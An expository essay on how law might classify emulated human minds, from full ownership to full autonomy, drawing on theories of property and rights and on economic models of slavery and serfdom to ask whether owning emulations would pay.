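# The legal status of emulated human minds, from ownership to autonomy

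## Emulated minds and what a legal status is made of

An emulated mind, or emulation, is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one. An emulation would fit badly into a legal system that sorts the world into people and property. It would remember a human childhood and hold human opinions, but it would also be a file on somebody's hardware, and whoever controlled the hardware could copy, pause or delete it. Legislators might class it as the hardware owner's property, as a person with the same standing as anyone else, or as something in between, which covers many different arrangements.

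### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three parts. Researchers first record the living brain to learn how its neurons behave. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron and every synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) through the images to produce a map, and people correct its mistakes. Finally, the researchers build a model in which each neuron is a small set of equations, connect the neurons according to the map, tune the model to match the recordings, and run it with inputs from a real or simulated body. Present methods destroy the brain in mapping it, so the original (the person whose brain it was) would be dead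 before the emulation first ran.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a chatbot trained on someone's diary, which is not an emulation however closely it imitates the person. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the chatbot would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

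Fruit flies give the best current picture of the method and its gaps. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) took the wiring map of one adult fly's 172,433 neurons and ran it, untrained, in a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources scattered among walls. When the team shuffled which neurons connect to which, but kept the number of connections per neuron the same, the figure fell to 18%. The wiring therefore accounts for a good deal of the behaviour, but not all of it. The neuron that triggers an escape take-off could not drive its motor neuron until the team added, by hand, an electrical junction that the map lacks.

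Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says that nobody has uploaded a fly, because a wiring map counts the synapses between two neurons but omits their exact strength and delay. Lifelike behaviour is also weak evidence of emulation. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, joined a worm's wiring to a fly's simulated body and trained a network to translate between them. The model produced highly realistic fly walking even though it was biologically meaningless. A court therefore could not decide whether a program was an emulation of a dead man by listening to it talk.

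By late 2026 the field had maps of the fly's whole nervous system, including one of a male fly that Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. For larger animals it had only fragments. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) mentions a model of 230,000 neurons from the visual cortex of the mouse, which has 70 million neurons in total. The largest human sample that Zanichelli and colleagues list is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain.

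Estimates of when a human brain will first be emulated differ by some eighty years. The Allen Institute expects fly and zebrafish emulations within three to eight years and a human one in "a few decades". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which sets aside any help from human-level AI, gives the mid-2040s at the earliest and notes that most such dates refer to emulating a few seconds of brain activity. The estimate on the Metaculus question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073 in late 2025. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024, whose median estimate was 2125. The respondents put the chance that a preserved brain's structure holds enough information for an emulation at around 40%.

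This report still assumes that someone succeeds, and that the emulation can suffer and make choices. Otherwise the legal question has little point, because a ban on tormenting something that feels nothing protects nobody. The assumption is open to dispute. Among the researchers in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Ila Fiete thinks a transfer of consciousness could be possible, Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how, and Caitlin Lienkaemper points out that scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness.

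### Copying, speed, pausing and erasure

Four technical facts about emulations strain laws that legislators wrote for people with bodies.

The first is exact copying. A running emulation consists of numbers in a computer's memory, and anyone who saves those numbers can start a second emulation from them. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron in a fairly simple model of the mouse brain. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take up between 1.3 and 2.6 petabytes, which would fit on fewer than a hundred large hard drives. A more detailed model would need more. The copy remembers everything up to the moment of the save and develops separately afterwards. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole brain emulation*, expected copyable brains to have a substantial economic impact. If five emulations all remember signing for a loan, a court would need a rule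 for deciding which of them owes the money, even though philosophers disagree about whether a copy is the same person as its original.

Emulations can also run at different speeds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times real time. At full speed, that is $4,000 to $16,000 per hour of experience, a range that includes the $7,620 that Metaculus forecasters expect for the first one. Legal terms run on calendar time, so a one-year employment contract would last five subjective years for an emulation at five times normal speed, and a ten-year prison sentence would last two subjective years for an emulation slowed to a fifth.

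Pausing an emulation has a faint human precedent. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity can stop too. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite the fact that long-term memories survive this as evidence that memory lies in stable structure. Such an arrest lasts only minutes, while an emulation could stay paused for a century. Restoring an emulation from an older save is stranger, because it erases everything the emulation has experienced since. Someone who mistreated an emulation on Tuesday could restore Monday's version, leaving the only witness with no memory of the mistreatment. Existing law has no obvious category for this act, which resembles injury, drugging and killing but matches none of them well.

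A murder inquiry usually begins with a body or a missing person. Erasing an emulated mind leaves no body, and nobody would miss a copy that ran for a week on private hardware if its operator never disclosed it. If a backup survives, it is also unclear whether the person who deleted the running version killed anyone or only erased a few days of someone's memory.

### Persons and things

In law, a "person" is anything that can hold rights and owe duties. A thing can do neither, but persons can have rights in it, as a landlord and a tenant both have rights in a flat.

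Human beings are natural persons, and in modern law they have that status from birth. Companies, universities and many other bodies are artificial legal persons, created by statute or charter. Legal personhood does not depend on having a mind, since a shell company with no staff is a legal person and a dog is not. Being human has not always been enough for full legal standing either. Under coverture, the old English and American law of marriage, a wife could not enter into legal relations of her own.

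A legal person can also have some rights without having others. A small child can own a house but can't sell it. A company can own property, make contracts and sue for harm (the private-law rights), but it cannot marry and in most places cannot vote. Its shareholders vote on its affairs and have a claim on its profits. Lawyers would say they own shares and not the company itself, but this arrangement is still hard to reconcile with the view that, by definition, nobody else can hold a stake in a legal person.

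### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Ownership comes apart in the same way. In 1961 the legal scholar A. M. Honoré set out eleven "standard incidents" of ownership, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* summarises. Applied to an emulation, they would be:

1. possession: sole control of the machine and the files;
2. use: setting the emulation to work for oneself;
3. management: deciding who else may use it, and how;
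4. income: keeping what it earns;
5. capital: consuming or destroying it, which here means erasure;
6. security: protection against anyone who would take it away;
7. transmissibility: selling it or giving it to someone else;
8. absence of term: ownership that does not lapse after a fixed period;
9. no harmful use: a ban on using it to harm others;
10. liability to execution: creditors may take it for the owner's debts;
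11. residuary character: when a lease or other lesser right ends, that right returns to the owner.

People often split these up. A tenant has possession and use of a house while the landlord takes the income. In a trust, one person manages the property and another benefits from it. The owner of a protected historic building can live in it, rent it out or sell it, but can't knock it down.

Honoré's list of the incidents of ownership suits umbrellas, one of his own examples, better than it suits minds. The ninth item, the prohibition of harmful use, protects other people from the thing owned but does not protect the thing itself. The list also omits copying, because objects like umbrellas cannot be copied digitally. The closest parallel is copyright law, which already separates the right to destroy from the right to copy, since the buyer of a novel may burn it but may not print another copy.

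Honoré's list covers what an owner can do. In 1913, the American jurist W. N. Hohfeld had already asked what those rights mean for everybody else. He argued that people use "right" loosely for four different legal positions, each paired with a position held by another party. For example, my claim that you stay off my land is equivalent to your duty to stay off it. The table gives his four pairs, first with an owner holding the position and then with the emulation holding it.

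| Position | What the other party has | In an owner's hands | In the emulation's hands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Duty | Strangers must not delete the owner's file | The owner must not torment the emulation |
| Liberty (Hohfeld's "privilege") | No claim | The owner may run it at any hour, and nobody can object in law | The emulation may decline a job, and nobody can sue it for that |
| Power | Liability to have one's legal position changed | The owner can sell it, so that everyone's duties now run to the buyer | The emulation can sign a contract and so bind itself and its employer |
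| Immunity | Disability (inability to make the change) | Nobody else can sell it | The owner cannot sell it |

*‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* joins the two schemes by recasting Honoré's incidents as combinations of Hohfeld's relations. This exposes choices that ordinary wording hides, such as to whom an owner owes a duty not to treat an emulation cruelly. If the owner owes the duty only to the state, officials can choose whether to enforce it, and the emulation can remain a thing, however well protected. If the owner owes it to the emulation, the emulation holds a claim and is to that extent a person, even if somebody else collects all its earnings. A right to refuse copying likewise combines a claim that nobody make a copy, a power to waive that claim when the terms are good, and an immunity that prevents the owner from waiving it on the emulation's behalf.

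On the bundle theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, property is whatever collection of entitlements the law grants, and when several people hold entitlements in one resource, it is meaningless to ask which of them is the real owner. Critics who deny that property is only a bundle answer that ownership of ordinary movable objects is very similar across countries. Many of them think an owner must have at least some power to exclude others from the object, to use it, and to manage or dispose of it. By that standard, an investor who may collect a tenth of an emulation's wages, and nothing else, doesn't own the emulation and is closer to a creditor. The dispute is mostly about what to call such intermediate cases, and neither side denies that a legislature could create them.

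Eleven incidents of ownership, each held by either an owner or the emulation, give 2,048 possible legal statuses. Dividing an incident between two investors or abolishing it would add more. Most of these combinations would be pointless, and the economist Robin Hanson has proposed a much shorter list that runs from outright ownership to full autonomy. The incidents also depend on one another. An emulation with legal title to its wages will not keep them for long if someone else may erase it at will, because that person can demand payment for not doing so.

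## The arrangements from full ownership to full autonomy, defined

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that supply and demand can predict the price of an emulation's labour but not whether emulations "would be slaves or fully autonomous citizens", the two ends of his list. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), which describes an economy that runs on emulations, or "ems", covers the arrangements in between in a section called "Rights". The book's published summary covers the legal question in a few lines: "many possible legal regimes" could govern the creation of ems, slavery is possible, and ems who can veto copies feel more strongly that their existence is their own. A later chapter, *Rules*, refers back to the "wide range of legal environments" in the section on rights. The definitions below draw on the summary and on a 1994 essay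 and a 2016 blog post in which Hanson goes into more detail.

### Three rights and four packages

Hanson argued with a fellow economist, Bryan Caplan, over whether emulations would end up as slaves. He then read up on the economics of slavery and reported the results in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He treats control over a person as three separate property rights: over the person's pain, actions and income. If someone else owns all three, the person is a slave.

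Hanson sorts the ways slave owners have used these rights into four packages. Under full control, the slave decides almost nothing, and the owner uses pain, or the threat of it, to extract specific work that the slave hates, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Under mixed control, the slave chooses how to do much of the work, seldom suffers deliberate pain, and keeps some leftover income or status. Mixed control was more common for domestic slaves, slaves with good chances to escape, and slaves whose jobs needed care and creativity. Some slaves under mixed control could eventually buy their freedom.

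In the debt package, the person must pay off a loan but otherwise mostly chooses their own job, home and way of life. Hanson pairs debt with sharecropping, in which the owner takes a percentage of earnings instead of a fixed sum, and notes that slaves in the cities of the American South commonly paid some mixture of the two. Ransom means selling the rights back to the person or their associates. The buyers often pay on credit, so ransom is mainly a way to move from slavery to debt.

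The scheme separates who holds the rights from how the holder uses them, which the word "slave" combines. Hanson deplores the war and theft that supplied most slaves, but thinks the main reason to dislike slavery itself is full control, because the other packages closely resemble deals that free people make. Employees sell something close to mixed control for the working day, and many people borrow money or sell a percentage of their business income.

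Hanson is persuasive about what an ordinary day would be like, but less so about security. A slave under mixed control keeps her tips because her owner lets her, and a new owner can stop this at once. In Hohfeld's terms, she has no claim to the tips and no immunity against losing them, whereas an employee has both and can also resign. Hanson partly concedes this when he says that the harder it is to change jobs, the more a job resembles mixed slavery. A definition of an emulation's legal status therefore has to state what the law lets each party decide, regardless of what a kind owner allows.

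### Seven decisions

Control over pain, actions and income largely describes the bondage of people with one body each. An emulation's position also depends on who may sell, copy, pause or end it, so there are seven decisions to allocate.

Work covers which jobs the emulation does, for whom and for how long. Treatment extends Hanson's right over pain to everything anyone does to the emulation's experience, including its surroundings, its company and any experiments on it. Hanson expects even poor emulations to live in virtual comfort, without hunger or sickness. But in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he also warned that someone could torture an uploaded mind without leaving any direct physical evidence.

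Income, sale and copying have their plain meanings. Pausing includes slowing down, since a pause is only the slowest speed.

Ending an emulation means stopping it for good, which includes making sure no one can restart it from an archived copy. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. Restoring an emulation to an earlier save is best treated as both ending and copying.

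The table allocates the seven decisions under five arrangements. "Owner" means a person or company other than the emulation itself.

| Arrangement | Work | Treatment | Income | Sale | Copying | Pausing | Ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ownership | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Limited ownership | Owner | Owner, within legal limits | Owner | Owner | Owner, unless the law restricts it | Owner, unless the law restricts it | Owner, unless the law restricts it |
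| Founding debt | Emulation | Emulation | Emulation, after repayments | Nobody can sell the emulation; the lender can sell the loan | Emulation, within the loan's terms | Emulation, unless it defaults | Emulation, within the loan's terms, unless it defaults |
| Divided ownership | Emulation, or investors if they have votes on it | Emulation, or investors if they have votes on it | Emulation and investors, by shares | Nobody can sell the emulation; investors can sell their shares | Emulation, or investors if they have votes on it | Emulation, or investors if they have votes on it | Emulation, or investors if they have votes on it |
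| Full autonomy | Emulation | Emulation | Emulation | Nobody | Emulation | Emulation | Emulation, as far as the law allows any adult |

Full autonomy means the legal rights and duties of a free adult, which determines most of the entries in the bottom row. For instance, nobody can sell a free adult, and she can't sell herself into slavery. But no adult has ever been copied, or paused in the way an emulation could be, so the entries in those two columns extend the rule that a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without her consent. A legislature would have to decide whether to accept that extension.

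### The contract lawyer

An example from Hanson's 1994 essay can serve for every row. Someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer, who is indifferent to having more people like herself around. She would keep her painting, spouse and job, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson reasons that she might well agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living. For that, the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it started with, would have to cover some minimum standard of living.

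If wages were far enough above the minimum, she might agree even if the copy began in debt for its own brain and body. In a footnote he adds that the lender might share more of the risk than lenders usually do, which would make the loan "more like a joint investment". The example already includes a founding debt, which is a loan the emulation must repay for its creation, and the beginnings of divided ownership.

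Suppose the copy is running, and the firm that paid for her wants her to spend the next few years checking the small print of photocopier leases. She loathes the idea. In Hanson's scenario, the lawyer would normally have asked about the job before agreeing to be copied, so the copy may remember approving it, but it feels different now that she has to do it herself.

Under full ownership, the copy has to check the leases, because her refusal has no legal effect. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* describes the same position for today's AI systems, which belong to whoever creates them, cannot sell their labour under enforceable contracts, and have no right to keep what it earns or to refuse work. The firm can also hurt the copy until she complies, erase her and start again from a save, or sell her to a harsher owner. If the firm did none of this and gave her a bonus for every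 error she found, that would be Hanson's mixed control, but it would still be full ownership in law because the firm could stop the bonuses at any time.

Limited ownership also leaves her with the leases, but it takes away some of the firm's threats. The weakest limits would resemble animal welfare rules. Anders Sandberg has proposed virtual painkillers for simulated laboratory mice, which would spare a mouse pain without giving it any say in the experiment. George Dvorsky, who wrote the io9 interview, went further in 2010 with a list of rights for conscious, human-like emulations, which Hanson quotes in *Random Rights Are Bad* on Overcoming Bias. They include the rights not to be shut down against one's will, not to be experimented upon, and to have full access to one's own source code. A legislature could grant any of these rights to an emulation that somebody else owns.

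How much such limits help the copy depends on what the firm can still do to her. If the law only stops the firm from causing her pain and shutting her down, the firm can still run her very slowly, keep her in an empty grey room or sell her. The wording of the law also affects whether she can choose to be shut down. Dvorsky's phrase "against one's will" lets her waive the protection, whereas a flat ban on erasure would force her to continue even if she would rather stop for good than read another lease.

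With a founding debt, the copy owns herself and can turn the job down. The lender can only demand repayment, although it may sell the loan to another lender. She has to find work that covers the repayments and her running costs. Hanson writes of copies who gamble on a venture, run out of money and have to be "evicted" from brain and body. If her contract lets the lender repossess her hardware, she can refuse work only as long as her savings last, and if she defaults, she no longer decides whether she is paused or ended. This kind of founding debt is much closer to ownership than the name suggests. The threat is much milder if the lender can claim only part of her future wages.

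Hanson suggests that lenders could discourage deliberate default by refusing to lend to an entire copy family (all the emulations descended from one original) once any member had defaulted on purpose. The lender would then have no power over the lawyer's choice of job, but a thousand near-identical copies of her would have a reason to pressure her about it.

Divided ownership replaces the fixed repayment with a percentage of her income. If the investors hold only this claim, she can turn down the leases and choose more pleasant work that pays less, and the investors will earn less too. Hanson points out that a government with an income tax has a similar claim on its citizens. People can also enter this arrangement voluntarily. In 1994 he advised human readers to consider selling fractions of their future wages, so that they would lose less if emulations pushed wages down.

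Under divided ownership, the copy's position depends largely on what the investors can vote on. Suppose they hold 60% of the votes, and her founding contract puts her choice of work to a vote. They can then commit her to the leases over her objection. But they can't make her read carefully, and unless they can also vote on her treatment or on pausing her, they have little except money to persuade her with. If the votes cover everything and she is always in the minority, she is under full ownership, with the investors jointly as her owner.

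A fully autonomous copy can refuse the job without anyone's permission. But she still has to pay for her hardware. If competition has pushed her pay down to a subsistence wage, which only just covers the cost of running her, she can't turn down work for long without savings. Hanson describes how she could stay free by running more slowly, an option no human worker has. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so at a tenth of her usual speed, a month's savings would last ten months, although she would feel only one month pass.

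### Why the arrangements do not form a single line

The top and bottom rows of the table are easy to rank, since a fully autonomous emulation has at least as much say as a fully owned one over every decision. The rows between them are harder to rank. With a fixed debt, the lawyer keeps everything she earns above the repayment, but one bad year can ruin her. An investor with a 30% share takes nothing in a year when the lawyer earns nothing, but may go on collecting for as long as she works. Which arrangement leaves her freer depends on whether she is more afraid of ruin or of never paying the investor off.

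A legislature could also combine parts of different arrangements. It might let the firm own the lawyer, set her hours and keep her fees, but require her consent to every new copy. This copy veto would be useful even to an emulation with no other rights. If she is good at her work, much of her value to the firm lies in the further copies it could make, so she could trade her consent for a better job.

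The firm could still use its other powers to make the veto worthless. It could make her miserable until she agreed. It could also restore her to that morning's save each time she refused, then ask again in different words until she agreed. Hanson raised a similar concern in 1994, that people would try out ways of changing an upload's values by rerunning experiments from identical starting points. To be worth much, the veto would have to cover restoration as well as copying, and the law would have to stop the firm from punishing a refusal.

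The reverse case is an emulation that is free in every other respect but lacks the right to end, the legal power to have itself stopped for good. Hanson expects emulations usually to have a right to suicide, and some philosophers would say that owning oneself includes it. Vallentyne, in *Libertarianism, Self-Ownership and Consensual Killing*, holds that autonomous agents initially own themselves as fully as anyone can own a car, and a car's owner may usually destroy it or have someone else do so.

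His claim is about morality, and the law often differs. Many countries that treat adults as free still punish anyone who helps them to die, and an emulation would usually need such help because somebody else would be looking after its archive. Taken literally, the comparison with a car would also allow the lawyer to sell herself. Full self-ownership in that sense therefore differs from the legal freedom of an ordinary adult on both selling oneself and ending one's own existence.

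An emulation with a copy veto, the power to refuse copying, might still have no right to copy itself. Hanson suggests that some copy families would centralise the decision about how many copies to make, to keep up the price of their labour. A lawyer in such a family could be free of owners, lenders and investors and still need her relatives' approval before making another copy.

Copies of the same person can also differ in status. The lawyer could be a free citizen in one city while somebody runs a stolen copy of her in a locked room and treats it as property. The stolen copy might have every right in the bottom row of the table but no way to use any of them. Hanson argues in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, that the temptation to enslave emulations would grow with the gap between an emulation's market wage and its running cost.

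### Disagreement about which arrangement would arise

Hanson and Caplan mean much the same thing by slavery but expect very different futures. Hanson argues that the first emulations would be successful people who volunteered for scanning in a world that forbids slavery. He says most of their jobs would be too complex for full control to work well, and that for typical jobs "debt should be good enough". He concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy.

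Caplan (2016) replied that a large majority of emulations would probably be "effectively slaves". He argues that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not treat them as human either. Humans would choose which brains to copy and could pick docile ones. An employer could also find out exactly what an emulation could do by running a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, then threaten every later copy with horrible pain for falling short. This forecast is about how people would treat emulations rather than their legal status, so it could come true under limited ownership, or even under nominal freedom if nobody enforced the law.

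The two economists also judge slavery by different standards. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious and, assuming they aren't, calls his scenario "a great outcome" because humans would be rich and safe and nobody would suffer. If emulations can suffer, the same forecast describes the enslavement of most of the people alive at the time. Hanson warned in 1994 that treating uploads as property might be "especially unwise" because they could revolt, as slaves and other sharply segregated classes have in the past. He thought the best way to keep the peace was to let uploads live, work and trade among everyone else. This prudential argument would be much weaker if owners bred their emulations for docility, as Caplan expects.

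## What economic models say about owning an emulated mind

A firm that only wanted money would make the effort to own emulations, or to breed them for docility, only if an owned worker earned it more than a hired one. Economists have studied that comparison for decades in the cases of serfs and slaves, and their models give fairly exact conditions for when full ownership is profitable.

### Why landlords wanted serfs

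Russian peasants were free before about 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published as a journal article in 1970), Domar argued that they lost their freedom partly because Russia was conquering huge areas of good, thinly settled farmland over the same period, even though the new land ought to have made them better off.

The Muscovite state needed a large army and could not pay for it out of taxes, so it gave its servicemen estates and expected the peasants there to support them. But a peasant who could start his own farm would not work for a landlord for less than he could earn on that farm, and a landlord who paid him that much had nothing left over. The servicemen could live off their estates only after the government took away the peasants' right to leave. After that, landlords no longer had to outbid one another for workers, and each could keep most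 of what his peasants produced above subsistence.

Domar thought similar reasoning explained how serfdom can end. As the population grows and land becomes scarce, free workers compete for jobs until their wages barely keep them alive. A free worker then costs hardly more than a serf and is probably less trouble. Owning people becomes pointless, and "they become free provided they stay poor". Landlords still do well because they can live on the rent from their scarce land. The economist Paul Krugman later retold the argument in a short essay that Hanson quotes, saying there is no point in enslaving a man unless his wage as a free worker would be well above the cost of his food, housing and clothes.

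Domar also gave a rule for when an owner would let his slaves go. If P is what a worker produces in a year and W is what the worker costs, the owner frees his slaves only when

P(free) − P(slave) > W(free) − W(slave)

Employing a free worker is more profitable than owning a slave only if the free worker's extra output exceeds the extra cost. Free labour can be far more productive and still fail this test, because the technical progress that raises a free worker's output tends to raise the wage too, while the cost of keeping a slave need not change.

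### Ten dollars against a hundred

Hanson applied the argument to emulations in his Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* In his made-up example, an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, so an owner saves $90 a year on each emulation. If a free emulation's output is worth about what it earns, an owned one could be sullen and incompetent, do a fifth of the work, and still make its owner $10 a year.

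At a wage of $11 the saving is $1, so an owned emulation that does 10% less work than a free one loses its owner money. The table also shows a wage in between, and the fine that would cancel the saving if an illegal owner ran a 1% risk of conviction each year.

| Free wage | Yearly saving from owning | Loss of output that cancels it | Fine that cancels it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $90 | 90% | $9,000 |
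| $20 | $10 | 50% | $1,000 |
| $11 | $1 | 9% | $100 |

People who worry that emulations will be poor often propose a minimum wage or a limit on copying. Hanson argues that both would keep wages well above running costs, giving firms with secret computers a strong reason to copy emulations against their will and torture them into working. If firms that obey the law paid $100 for work that cost a secret firm $10, the secret firm could sell at the same prices and keep the difference. Hidden emulations might be very hard to find, so Hanson thinks it "far more robust" to let wages fall to near subsistence.

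The arithmetic is right, but a government can change more than the wage. A heavier fine deters secret ownership just as a lower wage does, provided inspectors catch some offenders. The dilemma also arises only if the government helps emulations through their pay. Suppose a government instead taxed computing hardware at the point of sale and shared the proceeds among registered emulations. Anyone running hidden emulations would pay the tax on every machine and receive none of the proceeds, so the policy would make free emulations richer and secret ownership less profitable. However, a payment per emulation would also reward people for making more copies.

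It is also uncertain whether scarce, well-paid labour leads to coercion. The Black Death made labour scarce in England after 1348, yet serfdom did not come back. Domar admitted that he had no economic explanation that fitted the facts, and resorted to a political one. According to the blog post *The Causes of Serfdom (and Slavery)* (2009), Krugman also thought the puzzle was unsolved.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models two opposing effects of labor scarcity. When workers are few, the goods they make sell for more, so forcing extra work out of them is more profitable. But scarcity also raises what workers could earn elsewhere, which makes them harder to hold. Coercion rises only if the effect on prices is larger. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie) applied this framework to 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that, on balance, more land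 per worker went with more coercion, though the effect shrank as land became more plentiful.

For emulations, the effect of a high minimum wage would depend on whether they could leave. An emulation that can move itself to another city's computers gains from a high minimum wage there, because its employer has to treat it well enough to keep it. A stolen copy on a sealed machine can't take a job at that wage, so a high minimum wage only makes its work more valuable to the thief. Hanson's warning is therefore about secret, illegal ownership, and is a much weaker argument against a minimum wage for emulations who can quit.

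### Thin margins on millions of copies

Owning emulations could be worthwhile even at a margin of $1 a year each, because an owner might be able to make ten million copies within a week and earn $10 million a year from them. A slaveholder in Domar's model could not acquire that many slaves so quickly.

Scale also multiplies the losses. Running ten million owned emulations at $10 each costs $100 million a year. If free emulations in the same jobs would produce $110 million, and the owned ones do 5% less, the owner's profit falls from $10 million to $4.5 million. If they do 10% less, the owner loses $1 million. The case for owning depends on how owned labour compares with hired labour after the cost of supervision, and at a wage of $11 almost any difference could change the result.

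In the comments on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*, one reader pointed out that if emulations earn only 0.1% more than they cost to run, a monitoring system that adds 0.1% to the cost uses up the whole surplus. The same reader suggested that an owner could avoid this expense by raising a single emulation under brutal discipline, copying it, and only pretending that the punishments would continue. Every copy would remember that the threats had been real, and the cost of the training, spread over millions of copies, would be close to nothing.

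Another reader doubted that anyone would need to go to such lengths. Whoever owns the processors can rent them to a legally free, highly driven emulation and take almost everything she earns, because her alternative is not to run at all. Hardware here plays the role that land plays at the end of Domar's story. If the emulation's earnings slip, a more productive one outbids her for the machine.

Copying also changes who would profit from a legal trade in emulations. According to Domar, buyers in the well-organised slave market of the American South earned little more than ordinary interest, because the price of a slave already included the expected profit. That profit went to breeders, and it lasted because people reproduce slowly. Emulations could be copied quickly, so with many competing sellers, the price of a copy would fall towards the cost of making it, and wages would fall with it.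 A large profit would last only where somebody controlled the supply, for instance by holding the only archive of an exceptional surgeon, and these emulations would be the most worth owning or stealing.

### Pain, effort and care

How much less an owned emulation would produce than a free one depends on the job. In *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, Barzel (1977) began by arguing that a free worker picks a pace that leaves her some pleasant hours. An owner gains nothing from those hours, so he sets the pace and the length of the day to get the most output after paying for food and upkeep. If supervision cost nothing, slaves would therefore always produce more than equally able free workers.

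An owner has to find out what each slave can do and then make the slave do it. Barzel retells a story from the nineteenth-century traveller Frederick Law Olmsted about a clever slave who should have earned an estate $150 a year. One year his wages came to $18 and his medical bills to $45. The estate's executor then offered him his freedom for about $400, which he soon paid by working overtime in a tobacco factory and with some help from a free brother. Barzel argues that slavery survived only in kinds of work where the extra output from forcing slaves to work harder was worth more than the cost of policing them.

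An owner could prevent some kinds of evasion far more cheaply with emulations than with enslaved people. An emulation couldn't fake an illness on hardware that logs its every state, and it couldn't run away from a sealed machine. But a log of hours worked would not show whether an emulated lawyer had read a contract clause properly, so someone competent would have to read the clause again to check.

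*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea 1984) centres its model on this difference between effort and care. Pain and fear make people exert themselves, which suits digging and hauling, where an overseer can easily see who is slacking. They also make people clumsy and resentful, which does more harm when the work is delicate or the tools are easy to spoil. Owners therefore rely on rewards for careful work, including the chance to buy one's freedom. In the silver mines of colonial Potosí, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while free, skilled men cut it from the seam.

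Acemoglu and Wolitzky find a similar pattern without relying on the psychology of pain. In their model, an employer first spends money on "guns", meaning anything that makes refusing worse for the worker, such as guards or confiscated papers. The worker accepts any job worth at least u − g, where u is the value of her outside option and g is the harm the employer can do her if she refuses. Every increase in g therefore lets the employer offer less. Coercion and effort rise together in the model because an employer who wants great effort would otherwise have to pay bonuses often. Coercion also always lowers total welfare, because the employer spends resources only to move value from the worker to himself.

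In this model, a worker becomes worse off as she becomes more valuable to her present employer, because he spends more on coercing her. She therefore has a reason to avoid learning skills that are useful only to him, and even to damage his equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why coercion is rare in careful work, which often depends on such skills. The model also implies that trade leaves slaves worse off, even when their numbers stay the same, because a market moves them to the most productive employers, who use the most coercion.

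Complex work can favour either freedom or slavery. *Slavery and information* (Dari-Mattiacci, 2013) found that in both Rome and the Atlantic world, slaves whose work was hard for a master to judge had better chances of being freed. But *Slavery versus Labor* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira, 2021) argues that employers do better to own workers for simple and very complex tasks, and hire free workers mainly for the jobs in between. In simple tasks, punishment is a cheap way to get effort. In very complex ones, a worker who has learned the business is expensive to lose, and a slave can't resign.

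Job-specific skill discourages ownership in one model and encourages it in the other, perhaps because the models differ in who decides to acquire the skill. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider training that the employer pays for. In that case, coercion makes the employer invest more, because the worker can't take the benefit elsewhere. Ownership therefore suits skills that an employer can train into a worker, but works badly for skills that the worker must want to learn.

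Copying would make the second kind of skill easier to capture. A firm could treat one lawyer well for two years while she learned its clients and habits, then copy her and claim the copies as its property. The copies would already have the skill and could not unlearn it out of spite. But they could use it carelessly, so the firm would still have to motivate them.

### Caplan and Hanson on emulated slaves

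These models bear directly on a 2016 dispute between Caplan and Hanson. Caplan predicted that most emulations would effectively be slaves, and Hanson replied that debt would be enough without slavery. Caplan accepted only one self-interested reason for employers to treat workers better than slaves, namely that employers don't know exactly what their workers can do. He thought copying emulations would remove that reason.

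Caplan and Hanson disagree first about who would be scanned. In a review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, Caplan asked why emulations would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson looked for evidence and reported on Overcoming Bias that neither modern employers nor slave buyers seem to have cared much about docility. Slave prices in the American South were higher for men, skilled artisans, and slaves guaranteed to be healthy and not to run away. In personality research, docility correlates mainly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive.

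The guarantee against running away supports Caplan's case, since buyers evidently paid for a kind of obedience. But docility supports it less than he supposes, because someone who works devotedly without complaint will do so for a subsistence wage and needs no threats. A firm therefore gains less from owning emulations the more docile they are.

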